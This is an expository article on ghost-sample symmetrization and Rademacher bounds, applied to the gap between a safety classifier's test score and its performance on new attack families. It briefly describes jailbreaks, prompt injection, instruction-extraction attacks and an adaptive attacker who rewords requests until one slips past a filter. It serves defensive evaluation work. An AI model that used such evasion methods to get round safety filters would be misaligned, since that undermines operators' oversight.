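# Ghost-sample symmetrization and the gap between a safety classifier's test score and its performance on unseen attacks

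## What does a safety classifier's test score measure, and how can it be too high?

A safety classifier is a model that labels a prompt or a reply as harmful or harmless. Companies that offer large language models use these classifiers to filter what users send and what the model sends back. The term also covers refusal detectors, which decide whether a model's reply refuses the request. Researchers who test attacks need refusal detectors to count how often the model complied.

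Developers test a classifier on already labeled attacks, which usually resemble the ones in the training data. But people keep finding new ways to attack language models, and a classifier that catches nearly every attack in its test set may catch a much smaller share of new ones. Statistical learning theory, the mathematics of how far performance on a sample carries over to other data, has a standard technique for bounding this general type of shortfall, which compares the sample with an imaginary second one called a ghost sample. Whether the technique helps with new kinds of attack depends on what the test score measured.

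### What goes in and what comes out

*Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a current content-safety classifier from NVIDIA. It has 4 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards, and was made by further training Google's open model Gemma 3. It takes the user's prompt, along with any image and assistant reply, and labels the prompt and the reply as safe or unsafe. An operator can add a policy in ordinary prose, for instance on what a banking assistant may discuss. On request, the model also lists the categories of harm and writes out brief reasoning before the verdict, which takes longer and suits audits better than live filtering.

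A refusal detector has the narrower job of identifying whether a reply declines a request. Nous Research's 2025 model card, *Minos Refusal Classifier*, describes a small model that takes a question and its reply and returns "Refusal" or "Non-refusal" with a confidence score. It labels the answer "Paris" to a question about the capital of France a non-refusal with 99.8% confidence, and an assistant's refusal to write a phishing email a refusal with 99.2% confidence. The label describes only the reply, so declining a harmless request is still a refusal. Nous Research also counts replies that decline because the model lacks the ability.

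A search for words like "sorry" can count an answer as a refusal. For example, a reply to a medical question may open by being sorry to hear about the patient's discomfort and then give the advice. *sudoLLM* (2025), a paper on aligning language models for several user roles, gives this as the reason its experiments used a language model as the judge instead.

Some models do both jobs. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a classifier that labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe. When it judges a reply, it also adds a line on whether the reply was a refusal. The controversial label exists because safety policies differ. An operator can run the model in strict mode, which treats controversial text as unsafe, or loose mode, which treats it as safe.

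### Attack families

An attack family is a set of attack prompts that share one method or one source. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, sorts malicious inputs into four broad kinds, and they give a fair idea of the range:

- A harmful request asks outright for content that the model should not provide.
- A jailbreak wraps such a request in role-play or some other framing, in the hope of getting around the model's safety training.
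- A prompt injection hides instructions in material that an AI agent has to process, such as an email or a web page, so that the agent obeys whoever wrote the material.
- An extraction attack tries to get hidden information out of the system, such as the operator's confidential instructions.

Each of these kinds contains many families. For example, the role-play jailbreaks in one public collection form a family, and the jailbreaks that a particular automated search found form another. The boundaries between families are partly a matter of judgement, because two collections can share a template and a single collection can mix methods.

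### Risks, rates and AUC

The basic quantity in learning theory is the loss, a number between 0 and 1 for each prompt. In the simplest version, it is 0 when the classifier's label is right and 1 when it is wrong. *Lecture notes* (Blanchard, 2025) gives the standard definitions of two averages of this loss. Empirical risk is the average loss on the prompts in hand, and true risk is the expected loss on a fresh prompt from a stated distribution. True risk depends on that distribution, so the same safety classifier has a different true risk on last year's jailbreaks than on next year's.

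A single error rate also lumps together two different mistakes, missing an attack and flagging something harmless. Suppose a test set has 200 attack prompts and 800 harmless ones, with this outcome:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack prompts | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Harmless prompts | 16 | 784 | 800 |

The detection rate, or recall, is the share of attacks that the classifier flags, here 180 of 200, or 90%. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless prompts that it flags, here 16 of 800, or 2%. The empirical risk is 36 errors in 1,000 prompts, or 3.6%. Many developers instead report an F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the precision. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are attacks, here 180 of 196, or about 92%, so F1 is 0.91.

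One in five prompts in this test set is an attack, but attacks are much rarer in real traffic. If 100 out of 100,000 live prompts are attacks and both rates stay the same, the classifier catches 90 attacks and raises 1,998 false alarms, so more than 95% of its flags are wrong. Akinrele and Gowda (2026) note in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* that harmless prompts often dominate real traffic, and that even a modest false-alarm rate can make a filter unusable. Ordinary documents can cause these false alarms. Singh and colleagues name forms, scanned pages and charts as the main source of theirs, and suggest that such documents can resemble private data.

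A classifier usually derives its label from a score, such as the probability that the prompt is unsafe, and the system flags prompts that score above a threshold the operator picks. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. Akinrele and Gowda therefore distinguish two views of performance. In the deployment view, performance is the detection rate at a threshold set to give a false-alarm rate the operator can accept, say 1%. The ranking view uses no threshold and considers only whether attacks tend to score higher than harmless prompts.

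The usual measure for ranking is AUC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, with ties counting half. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Suppose three attacks score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and four harmless prompts score 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The attack scores higher in eleven of the twelve pairs, so the AUC is about 0.92. Yet any threshold that flags none of the harmless prompts misses the attack at 0.3, which leaves a detection rate of two in three. A classifier with a high AUC can therefore miss a whole family of attacks at the operator's threshold.

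### Where the overstatement comes from

A test score can be too high because the developer used the test prompts to fit or select some part of the classifier, because real attacks come from families missing from the data, or because attackers have studied the classifier. These causes need different remedies, and one poor result in deployment does not show which one was responsible.

A classifier's score can be too high when it is measured on the same prompts used to fit the classifier. Blanchard gives an extreme case in which the labels are coin flips, independent of the inputs. No rule can have a true risk below one half, but a rule that memorises the sample has an empirical risk of zero. To avoid this problem, one can hold out some data, train on the rest, and measure the error on the held-out data. For a classifier fixed in advance, the average loss on an independent sample equals its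 true risk on average, so only sampling error remains.

That guarantee weakens once people use the held-out prompts to make choices. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives its largest model an average F1 of 90.0 (out of 100) over seven English prompt benchmarks. According to a note under the table, the average uses whichever of the strict and loose modes did better on each benchmark. Either mode on its own averages about 86. The practice has some justification, since the benchmarks disagree about borderline content and each mode suits some of them. But an operator who deploys the model on new traffic has to pick a mode without seeing the labels, while the 90.0 depends on using the labels to pick. The same thing can happen slowly across a field. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reports critics' worry that researchers overfit to benchmarks over time by building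 models that exploit quirks of the data.

Even a clean held-out set doesn't measure how well a classifier handles new attack families if it comes from the same collections as the training data. Fomin describes how such a set can inflate the classifier's score. Many public datasets consist entirely of attacks or entirely of harmless text, so any feature that identifies the dataset also reveals the label. A classifier can then score well by learning that text formatted like the Enron archive, a well-known collection of office emails, is harmless and that text formatted like a certain jailbreak collection is not. This shortcut works on every held-out prompt from those collections but doesn't help the classifier with prompts from a new one.

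A little notation separates the two effects. Let the data hold K attack families with m prompts from each, and let f be the classifier. Then define:

- R₀(f), the empirical risk: the average loss of f on the K × m prompts in hand.
- R₁(f), the risk on known families: for each of the K families, take the expected loss on a fresh prompt from it, then average the K results.
- R₂(f), the risk on new families: the expected loss on a fresh prompt from a fresh family.

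R₂ makes sense only if "a fresh family" does, and that takes an assumption. There has to be a distribution over families, a random source from which past and future attack families both come. Granting it,

R₂(f) = R₀(f) + [R₁(f) − R₀(f)] + [R₂(f) − R₁(f)].

The identity holds because the intermediate terms cancel. The prompt-level gap, R₁ − R₀, is the error on fresh prompts from known families minus the error on the prompts in hand. The family-level gap, R₂ − R₁, is the error on new families minus the error on fresh prompts from known ones. If a classifier misses 1% of the attacks in hand, 3% of fresh attacks from the same families and 15% of attacks from new families, the prompt-level gap is 2 percentage points and the family-level gap is 12. Either gap can be negative, for instance when the new families are easier than the known ones.

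The decomposition comes from federated learning, in which separate devices or institutions, called "clients", train one model together while each keeps its own data. In *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?*, Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues (2021) defined the same two differences for clients that take part in training and clients that do not. They noted that the differences also apply to ordinary centralised training when the data come from a distribution of distributions. Wang, Long and Mao (2025), in *Generalization in Federated Learning*, write the sum as one equation with K clients. The algebra is the same with attack families in place of clients. Yuan and colleagues also point out that if every source had the same distribution, the gap between known and new sources would be zero for any model. This applies to attack families too, so the family-level gap exists because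 families differ.

A careful held-out test on known families estimates R₁, so the estimate includes the prompt-level gap but not the family-level gap. If the test prompts have guided the developer's choices, the estimate falls somewhere between R₀ and R₁. A family contains only attacks, so under the simple right-or-wrong loss its risk is the share of attacks that get through. A classifier that flagged every prompt would therefore have zero risk on all families, old and new. These risks are meaningful only alongside a false-alarm rate measured on a separate sample of harmless prompts.

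Neither R₁ nor R₂ accounts for attackers who have studied the classifier, because both average over sources of prompts that do not react to f. Someone who can query the classifier freely, or who has a copy of it, can keep rewording a request until one version gets through and then use only that version. The distribution of attacks then depends on f, and a small R₂ does not mean the classifier will stop them. Fomin also treats the shift to new data and the adaptive attacker as separate things to test for.

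### The ghost sample

True risk is an average over an entire distribution, which nobody can observe. A ghost-sample argument replaces it with the average error on a second finite sample, drawn independently from the same distribution as the real one. This second sample appears only in the proof, and nobody ever collects it. The online tutorial *Symmetrization (where we start seeing ghost samples)* calls it "an additional but virtual sample of data". With a modest loss of tightness, the proof can then replace a large difference between empirical and true risk with a large difference between average errors on the two samples, which depends only on what the classifiers do on a finite list of prompts. If both samples come from the known families, the comparison concerns the prompt-level gap. If the ghost sample instead consisted of whole new families from the same distribution over families,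 the comparison would be between families inside the training data and families outside it, as in the family-level gap. Wang and colleagues set up a construction of this kind for federated learning. They imagine the clients in pairs, and a coin flip decides which member of each pair takes part in training, while the other stands in for the clients that do not. A similar construction would be attractive for a safety classifier because it might bound the error on attacks that nobody has written yet, using only the families already collected.

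## How does the ghost-sample argument work?

The classical argument applies to n independent prompts from one distribution. If that distribution is a single attack family, the gap is the prompt-level gap. Let z₁, …, zₙ be the prompts with their correct labels, and let ℓ(f, z) be the loss of classifier f on z. R(f) is the true risk of f, and R̂(f) is its empirical risk on the n prompts. The developer picks f from a set F, which might contain every setting of a neural network's weights or only a few finished models.

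The developer's choice depends on the prompts. As Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, point out, this makes the empirical risk of the chosen classifier a biased estimate of its true risk, so the ordinary law of large numbers does not apply to it directly. The usual way around this is to bound the gap for every member of F at once. The quantity to bound is

G = E sup [R(f) − R̂(f)].

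Here "sup", the supremum, is the largest value over all f in F, and E averages over the random draw of the n prompts. G is the expected value of the largest gap in F. The classifier with the largest gap is the one whose empirical risk most understates its true risk, which need not be the one with the most errors. Whichever classifier in F the developer ends up with, its gap can't exceed the largest gap, so its expected gap is at most G.

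### Four prompts and two classifiers

A small example shows how choosing between classifiers creates a gap. Two classifiers, f₁ and f₂, are tested on four prompts. On each prompt exactly one of them is wrong, and a fair coin decides which. Both have a true risk of one half, so both are useless. If f₁ makes S errors on the four prompts, f₂ makes 4 − S. The classifier with fewer errors has the worst gap, which is |S − 2|/4.

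| Errors made by f₁ | Probability | Lower of the two empirical risks | Worst gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 4 | 2/16 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 or 3 | 8/16 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 6/16 | 0.5 | 0 |

So G = (2/16 × 0.5) + (8/16 × 0.25) = 0.0625 + 0.125 = 0.1875. A developer who keeps the classifier that scores better will report an error rate of about 31% on average, but it will get half of all fresh prompts wrong.

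### The proof

In real problems R(f) is unknown, so nobody can fill in such a table. The proof gets around this with a ghost sample z′₁, …, z′ₙ. Let R̂′(f) be the average loss of f on the ghost sample, and let E′ be the expectation over the ghost sample with the real sample held fixed.

1. Replace the true risk by the expected error on the ghost sample.

   G = E sup E′[R̂′(f) − R̂(f)]

On average, the error rate on n fresh "ghost" prompts equals the true risk, provided the ghost prompts are independent of the real ones and have the same distribution.

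2. Move the supremum inside the expectation.

   G ≤ E E′ sup [R̂′(f) − R̂(f)]

Someone who picks the worst classifier after seeing both samples does at least as well as someone who must pick before seeing the ghost sample. This is a case of Jensen's inequality and requires only that the averages exist, which they do when losses lie between 0 and 1 and F satisfies a technical condition.

3. Swap pairs at random. Let σ₁, …, σₙ be independent fair signs, each +1 or −1.

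   E E′ sup [R̂′(f) − R̂(f)] = E sup (1/n) Σ σᵢ [ℓ(f, z′ᵢ) − ℓ(f, zᵢ)]

A sign of −1 swaps a real prompt with its ghost partner, which changes no probabilities. This requires the two partners to have the same distribution and the pairs to be independent of one another, so that the prompts in one pair can be swapped without swapping those in the others.

4. Split the sum into two terms.

   … ≤ E sup (1/n) Σ σᵢ ℓ(f, z′ᵢ) + E sup (1/n) Σ (−σᵢ) ℓ(f, zᵢ)

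Searching for the worst classifier separately on each sample gives a total at least as high as one joint search. This follows from algebra and requires no assumptions about the data.

5. Combine the two terms.

   … = 2 E sup (1/n) Σ σᵢ ℓ(f, zᵢ) = 2 Rad(F)

   The terms are equal because the two samples have the same distribution and a fair sign stays fair when its direction flips.

From the third step on, E averages over both samples and the random signs. Rad(F), the Rademacher complexity of F on n prompts, measures how well the best member of F can match random signs by having high losses where the signs are positive and low losses where they are negative. The final expression no longer contains the ghost sample.

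*Quotient EM under Misspecification* (2026) carefully justifies the opening replacement. Given the real sample, the expected ghost average is still the true risk, because the two samples are independent. If the ghost prompts came from a different distribution, the first line would be false, and the rest of the proof would bound some other quantity.

The swapping step requires the prompts to be independent. Suppose a sample contains fifty rewordings of one template and the ghost sample contains fifty rewordings of another. Swapping a single pair leaves each sample with forty-nine rewordings of one template and one of the other. The source would almost never produce such a sample, so the swap changes the probabilities and the equality fails. The same requirement, that a swap leave the probabilities unchanged, determines what can be swapped when the ghost sample consists of new attack families.

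The proof is valid under its assumptions. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) presents it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every inference, and makes the conditions explicit. The sample has a product distribution, meaning that the examples are drawn independently from one source. The losses are bounded and measurable, so their averages are well defined. The set F is countable, so the supremum is measurable too, and the paper extends the result to many uncountable sets by reducing them to a countable part. Countability is no obstacle in practice, because a classifier stored on a computer has finitely many possible weight settings. The conditions that matter for safety classifiers are that the examples are independent and come from the same distribution.

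### The bound for the four prompts

The four-prompt case is small enough to show how much each inequality gives away. Let S′ be the number of errors that f₁ makes on four ghost prompts. For f₁ the difference between the ghost and real error rates is (S′ − S)/4, and for f₂ it is the opposite, so the larger of the two is |S′ − S|/4. The difference S′ − S behaves like the number of heads in eight fair tosses, minus four:

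| \|S′ − S\| | Probability | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2/256 | 8/256 |
| 3 | 16/256 | 48/256 |
| 2 | 56/256 | 112/256 |
| 1 | 112/256 | 112/256 |
| 0 | 70/256 | 0 |

The average is 280/256, or about 1.094. Dividing by four gives 0.273 for the ghost comparison, against a true value of 0.1875.

For the Rademacher complexity, let A be the sum of the signs on the prompts that f₁ gets wrong, and B the sum on the prompts that f₂ gets wrong. The supremum is the larger of A and B, divided by four. The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the distance between them, so

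Rad(F) = E[(A + B) + |A − B|] / 8.

A + B and A − B are each a sum of four fair signs, so A + B averages zero. The absolute value of A − B is 4 with probability 2/16, 2 with probability 8/16, and 0 otherwise, so it averages 1.5. Therefore Rad(F) = 1.5/8 = 0.1875, and the final bound is twice that, 0.375.

The bound is exactly double the true gap. Moving the supremum inside the expectation added 0.086, because the ghost sample has random fluctuations of its own. Splitting the sum added another 0.102, because it allows f₁ to be the worst classifier on one sample and f₂ on the other. The remaining steps are equalities, so they add nothing.

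### What Rademacher complexity measures

Random signs can stand in for random labels. Suppose that someone throws away the correct labels, marks each prompt harmful or harmless by a coin toss, and looks for the member of F that agrees best with these meaningless labels. With right-or-wrong losses,

2 Rad(F) = 1 − 2 × (the lowest error rate that F reaches on random labels, on average).

In the four-prompt case, the two classifiers always disagree, and the better of the two gets random labels wrong 31.25% of the time on average. The formula gives 1 − 2 × 0.3125 = 0.375, as before. If a set of classifiers can reproduce any labelling, its best fit to random labels has no errors and its bound is 1, which is uninformative because no gap can exceed 1. If the best fit still gets 48% of random labels wrong on average, the bound is 0.04.

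A good fit to the real labels is weak evidence that the chosen classifier has learned anything if the set it came from is rich enough to fit noise. The evidence is stronger if the set fits noise badly, because coincidence is then a poor explanation for the good fit. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf explain in *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) that measuring a set's complexity by its ability to fit noise, unlike using older measures, takes the distribution of the data into account, and that it usually leads to much sharper bounds.

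### Where the argument came from

The comparison of two samples goes back to Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*. They asked when the observed frequencies of a whole class of events will all lie close to the true probabilities. For a classifier, the event is that it mislabels a prompt. They took a sample of 2n observations, divided it into two "semi-samples", and proved that for n of at least 2/ε²

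P(worst gap > ε) ≤ 2 P(worst difference between the halves ≥ ε/2).

This result covers gaps in either direction, and its proof differs from the five steps above. Suppose some classifier's error rate on the first half differs from its true risk by more than ε, and fix that classifier. It was chosen without using the second half, so by Chebyshev's inequality its error rate there is within ε/2 of its true risk with probability at least one half. When it is, the classifier's error rates on the two halves differ by at least ε/2. Removing the unknown true risk therefore introduces a factor of two in the probability bound and halves the gap. For ε = 0.05, the condition on n requires at least 800 prompts.

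Vapnik and Chervonenkis then averaged over all rearrangements of the double sample. Two classifiers that make the same errors on these 2n prompts give the same result in the comparison, so only the number of distinct error patterns matters. That number is finite even when the set of classifiers is infinite. Vapnik and Chervonenkis did not use random signs or the term "ghost sample".

The signs were added later, and Koltchinskii's *Rademacher Penalties and Structural Risk Minimization* (2001) credits them to work from the early 1980s by Koltchinskii, Pollard, and especially Giné and Zinn, who used them to simplify the original proofs substantially. The paper proposed using the signed average, calculated from the data, as a practical measure of complexity. Counts of error patterns are often too pessimistic for the distribution at hand because they have to hold for every possible distribution.

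Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, gave the general form for losses between 0 and 1, and their proof contains the five steps above almost line by line. Their definition of the complexity differs from Rad(F) because it has an extra factor of two and takes the absolute value of the signed sum. For the losses in the four-prompt case, it gives 0.75 instead of 0.1875, so using a "Rademacher complexity" from one paper in a bound from another can produce an error of a factor of four.

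Bartlett and Mendelson also discuss the maximum discrepancy, which is related to the ghost sample but uses only real data. It is the largest difference that any function in the class has between its averages on two halves of the sample. It plays a similar role in their bounds, but the drawback is that it compares averages over n/2 prompts instead of n.

### How tight the bound is

A proof that uses two inequalities might give away far more than a factor of two in other cases. Matching lower bounds limit the damage. They apply to the two-sided gap |R(f) − R̂(f)|, and to a two-sided complexity, Rad±(F), which takes the absolute value of the signed average before the supremum. *Quotient EM under Misspecification* derives the two-sided upper bound from the one-sided one by adding the negative of every function to the set. For losses between 0 and 1, Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin state both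 directions together:

½ Rad±(F) − √(ln 2 / 2n) ≤ E sup |R(f) − R̂(f)| ≤ 2 Rad±(F).

Koltchinskii's version subtracts the slightly smaller term 1/(2√n), which is about 0.009 for 3,272 prompts. If the two-sided complexity were 0.10, the expected worst gap would be between about 0.04 and 0.20. With the same complexity but only four prompts, the lower bound would be negative and therefore uninformative. As n grows, the expected worst gap shrinks to zero exactly when the complexity does.

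This leaves limited room for a better proof of the same statement. *Improved Rademacher symmetrization through a Wasserstein based measure of asymmetry* (2016) sharpens the constants and cuts one coefficient in a textbook variance bound to a quarter. There is more room to improve the statement itself. The supremum runs over every classifier in F, including many that no sensible training procedure would produce, and the classifier the developer keeps may have a much smaller gap than the worst one. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin concede that bounding the chosen classifier's gap by the worst one looks very coarse, but add that in many situations no bound can improve on it by more than a constant factor without stronger assumptions.

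G is also an average over possible samples, whereas a developer has only one. Replacing a single prompt changes an average loss by at most 1/n, so the worst gap also moves by at most 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality converts this into a guarantee for the sample in hand. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F satisfies

R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + 2 Rad(F) + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

For 3,272 prompts and 95% confidence the last term is about 0.021. McDiarmid's inequality again relies on the prompts being independent.

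### Fixed classifiers and the best of M

Now suppose that the developer has settled on a single classifier before looking at the test prompts. F then has one member, there is nothing to take a supremum over, and the expected gap is

E[R(f) − R̂(f)] = R(f) − R(f) = 0.

The bound is exact for a single classifier. The expected gap is zero, and Rad(F) is also zero because the random signs average to zero whatever the losses are. In the four-prompt case, f₁ on its own has a gap of +0.5 as often as −0.5, and +0.25 as often as −0.25. The 0.1875 came entirely from picking the better of two classifiers after seeing their scores.

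Even when the expected gap is zero, the test score is subject to sampling error. A classifier with a true error rate of 10%, tested on 3,272 independent prompts, will typically score within about half a percentage point of that rate. The ghost-sample argument therefore matters only when someone also used the test prompts to fit or choose the classifier, not when a finished classifier is tested on fresh prompts from known families.

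The simplest kind of choice is from a list. A developer trains M candidates, tests all of them on the same n prompts and keeps the one with the lowest error. As long as the list was complete before the test, the expected gap of the winner is at most

√(ln M / 2n).

This bound has a short direct proof. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result about bounded random variables, implies that for any positive number λ, the average of exp(λ × gap) for one fixed candidate is at most exp(λ²/8n). For the largest gap, this average is at most the sum of the averages for all M candidates, which is at most M exp(λ²/8n). Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives G ≤ (ln M)/λ + λ/8n, and λ = √(8n ln M) minimizes the right-hand side.

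With M = 100 and n = 3,272, ln M is 4.605, and the bound is √(4.605/6,544), or about 0.027. Picking the best of a hundred candidates can therefore make the error rate look at most 2.7 percentage points too low on average. Because the bound depends on the logarithm of M, ten thousand candidates raise it only to 0.038. Halving the bound takes four times as many prompts. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the corresponding guarantee for a single test. With these numbers, all hundred measured error rates lie within about 3.6 points of their true values with 95% confidence.

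If a developer tunes repeatedly on the same test set, the list must include classifiers that were never built. Suppose the developer makes twenty yes-or-no decisions in a row, checking the test score before each one. The developer builds few classifiers but could have ended up with any of 2²⁰, about a million, depending on the scores. The list has to include all of them, which raises the bound to 0.046.

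The direct proof does not need a ghost sample, and for a short list of classifiers it gives a tighter bound than symmetrization. With two classifiers and four prompts, the direct bound is 0.294 and the symmetrization bound is 0.375. But when the list is infinite, the direct proof gives no finite bound, because ln M is infinite too.

For example, a classifier's threshold can be any number between 0 and 1, so there are infinitely many candidates. But if no two of the n prompts have the same score, a threshold can divide them in only n + 1 ways. Vapnik and Chervonenkis use the same count, for rays on a line, as their first example. Symmetrization reduces the problem to a finite list of prompts, so the formula for M candidates can be applied to error patterns instead of classifiers. For 3,272 prompts there are at most 3,273 patterns, which gives a Rademacher complexity of at most 0.035 and a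 bound of 0.070 on the expected gap. A set of networks with billions of weights can produce vastly more patterns than a single threshold can, so counting them gives a weaker bound.

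## Can the ghost sample be made of new attack families?

The proof for a single family extends to K families with almost no change. Each real prompt gets a ghost partner from its own family. The two partners still have the same distribution, so a coin flip can decide whether to swap them, even though the prompts in other pairs come from other families. The result bounds the prompt-level gap, R₁ − R₀, but not the error on new families, because the ghost prompts come from the same K families as the real ones.

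As an extreme case, suppose a classifier flags a prompt exactly when it contains one of K phrases, each the signature of a known jailbreak template. Every real and ghost prompt contains one of these phrases, so the error is zero on both samples, whatever their size, and the prompt-level gap is 0. But the classifier misses every prompt built on a new template, so the family-level gap is 1, the largest possible. Adding more real or ghost prompts from the old families would never reveal this problem. To reveal it, a ghost sample has to consist of families that the developer doesn't have.

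### A distribution over attack families

A ghost sample must have the same distribution as the real one, so a ghost sample of attack families requires a distribution over families. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2011), in *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample*, set up such a distribution for a medical problem. Flow cytometry measures physical and chemical properties of individual blood cells, and an expert then marks the cells of a certain type, such as lymphocytes. The aim is to label a new patient's cells using earlier patients' records. Each patient's cells follow a different distribution, and they assumed that these distributions are independent draws from a single distribution, μ. They argued that this is reasonable because patients differ, but nearly every cell type of interest tends to be high or low on most of the measured properties. Blanchard,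 Deshmukh and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, credit this two-stage draw to Baxter's work from 1997 and 2000.

For attacks, a patient becomes an attack family and a cell becomes a prompt. K families P₁, …, P_K are drawn independently from μ, then m prompts are drawn independently from each family. Let L(f, P) be the expected loss of classifier f on a fresh prompt from family P. R₁(f) is the average of L(f, P) over the K sampled families, and R₂(f) is its average over μ. Prompts from the same family are independent given that family, but they are dependent in the data set as a whole because they share the family's characteristics. The proof assumes that attack families are independent draws from one source, but whether real families behave this way is an empirical question.

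In the medical version, the classifier of Blanchard, Lee and Scott labels each cell using the new patient's whole unlabelled sample as an additional input, so it can adapt to the patient. A live filter usually receives a prompt without information about which other prompts belong to the same family, so it can't adapt in this way. The loss may be small. In a test with 10 patients for training and 25 for testing, the adaptive classifier mislabelled 2.29% of the new patients' cells, and an ordinary classifier trained on the pooled data mislabelled 2.32%. Much of the later work in this field, called domain generalization, uses ordinary classifiers. The field's "domains" correspond to attack families.

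### Running the proof twice

*Finding lost DG* (Li, Gouk and Hospedales, 2022) gives a version of the argument that closely follows the classical proof. The largest total gap in F, R₂ − R₀, is at most the largest family-level gap plus the largest prompt-level gap, so the paper can bound these two gaps separately.

For the prompt-level gap, they hold the K families fixed and pair each prompt with a ghost prompt from the same family, as above. Each of the K × m prompts gets one random sign.

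For the family-level gap they apply symmetrization to the families themselves:

1. Replace the risk on new families by the average risk on K ghost families Q₁, …, Q_K. These come from μ, independently of the real families, so their average risk equals R₂(f) in expectation. A ghost family is an entire distribution, so it is as if someone had unlimited prompts from it.

2. Move the supremum inside the expectation, which can only raise the value, as before.

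3. Swap whole families at random.

   E sup [R₂(f) − R₁(f)] ≤ E sup (1/K) Σ σⱼ [L(f, Qⱼ) − L(f, Pⱼ)]

Each family now has one random sign. All the prompts a family could produce change sides together, so a template is never separated from its rewordings. Both families in a pair are independent draws from μ, so swapping them changes no probabilities.

4. Split the sum and combine the two halves.

   … ≤ 2 E sup (1/K) Σ σⱼ L(f, Pⱼ)

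5. Replace each family's risk by the loss on a single prompt zⱼ from that family.

   … ≤ 2 E sup (1/K) Σ σⱼ ℓ(f, zⱼ)

The last step uses Jensen's inequality again. It is necessary because L(f, Pⱼ) is an average over every prompt the family could produce, so nobody can observe it. The result is an ordinary Rademacher complexity, calculated on one prompt from each of K different families.

So the ghost sample can consist of new attack families, provided that μ exists and the families are independent draws from it. But the proof's inequalities are looser here than they were for prompts. If all families had the same distribution, L(f, Qⱼ) and L(f, Pⱼ) would be equal, so the family-level gap and the expression in step 3 would both be zero. Step 4 splits the sum, so these terms no longer cancel, and the bound is positive whenever F contains classifiers with different error rates. Step 5 then uses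 only one of the m prompts from each family.

### The theorem and its terms

To get a guarantee for the data in hand, Li and colleagues apply McDiarmid's inequality at both levels. Replacing one prompt changes the worst prompt-level gap by at most 1/(Km). Replacing one family can change the worst family-level gap by as much as 1/K, because a classifier might catch everything in the old family and nothing in the new one. Their Theorem 1 then holds for losses between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, every f in F satisfies

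R₂(f) ≤ R₀(f) + 2 Rad(F, Km) + 2 Rad(F, K) + 3√(ln(2/δ) / 2Km) + 3√(ln(2/δ) / 2K).

Rad(F, Km) is the Rademacher complexity on the Km available prompts, and Rad(F, K) is the complexity on K of them, one from each family. Both average over the random signs only, so a developer could in principle calculate them from the data. Using complexities measured on the data is part of the reason for the factor of 3 in the last two terms. One unit accounts for chance variation in the worst gap, and the other two account for chance variation in the measured complexity, which the bound multiplies by 2. As stated, the theorem also requires the loss to change no faster than the classifier's output. The right-or-wrong loss violates this condition, but the proof never uses the condition.

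| Term | What it accounts for | What makes it smaller |
|---|---|---|
| R₀(f) | Errors on the prompts in hand | A better fit |
| 2 Rad(F, Km) | Fitting the particular prompts | More prompts in total, or a simpler F |
| 2 Rad(F, K) | Fitting the particular families | More families, or a simpler F |
| 3√(ln(2/δ) / 2Km) | Luck in which prompts came up | More prompts in total |
| 3√(ln(2/δ) / 2K) | Luck in which families came up | More families |

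The third and fifth terms depend on K and not on m. If a developer collects ten times as many prompts from the same families, these two terms don't change, while the fourth falls to about a third of its size, as does the second for typical sets of classifiers. With 20 families, the fifth term is 0.99 at 95% confidence. Even with unlimited prompts, the developer would know the classifier's exact error rate on each of the K families but would still have only K numbers from which to estimate an average over all families. The theorem of Blanchard, Lee and Scott already had terms of this kind, which shrink as the number of patients grows, however many cells each patient provides.

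The third term also depends on how well the set of classifiers F can fit noise on K prompts, which is much easier than fitting noise on Km prompts. A set that fits random labels badly on thousands of prompts may fit them perfectly on twenty. Li and colleagues conclude that a classifier meant for new families should be simpler than one meant for known families. They tested this on six image benchmarks by training linear classifiers on features from a fixed, pretrained network. They varied the regularization, a penalty that keeps the classifier simple, and the best setting for unseen domains was always stronger than the best setting for seen ones. This result supports the direction of the theorem's prediction, but it doesn't confirm the size of the theorem's terms.

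### From the average new family to the next one

R₂ is an average, so classifiers that fail in very different ways can have the same R₂. A classifier with an R₂ of 5% may miss 5% of the attacks in every new family, or miss one family in twenty completely and catch all the others. An operator who hears of a new jailbreak therefore can't tell from R₂ how often the classifier will miss it.

Li and colleagues get from the average to a single family with the one-sided form of Chebyshev's inequality, also known as Cantelli's inequality. Let V be the variance of f's error rate from one family to another. For a new family P from μ, with probability at least 1 − κ,

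L(f, P) ≤ R₂(f) + √(V × (1 − κ)/κ).

For κ = 0.05, the square root is about 4.4 standard deviations. If the classifier misses 5% of attacks on average and its error rate has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across families, then in 19 out of 20 new families it misses at most about 18% of the attacks.

In practice nobody knows V. The K families in hand give an estimate of it, but Li and colleagues warn that a classifier trained to have a low variance on those families won't necessarily have a low variance on new ones. They therefore replace V by something larger. An error rate lies between 0 and 1, so its square is no larger than the rate itself, and it follows that V is at most R₂(f). If A is an upper bound on R₂(f), such as the one from Theorem 1, the guarantee for a single family becomes

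L(f, P) ≤ A + √(A × (1 − κ)/κ).

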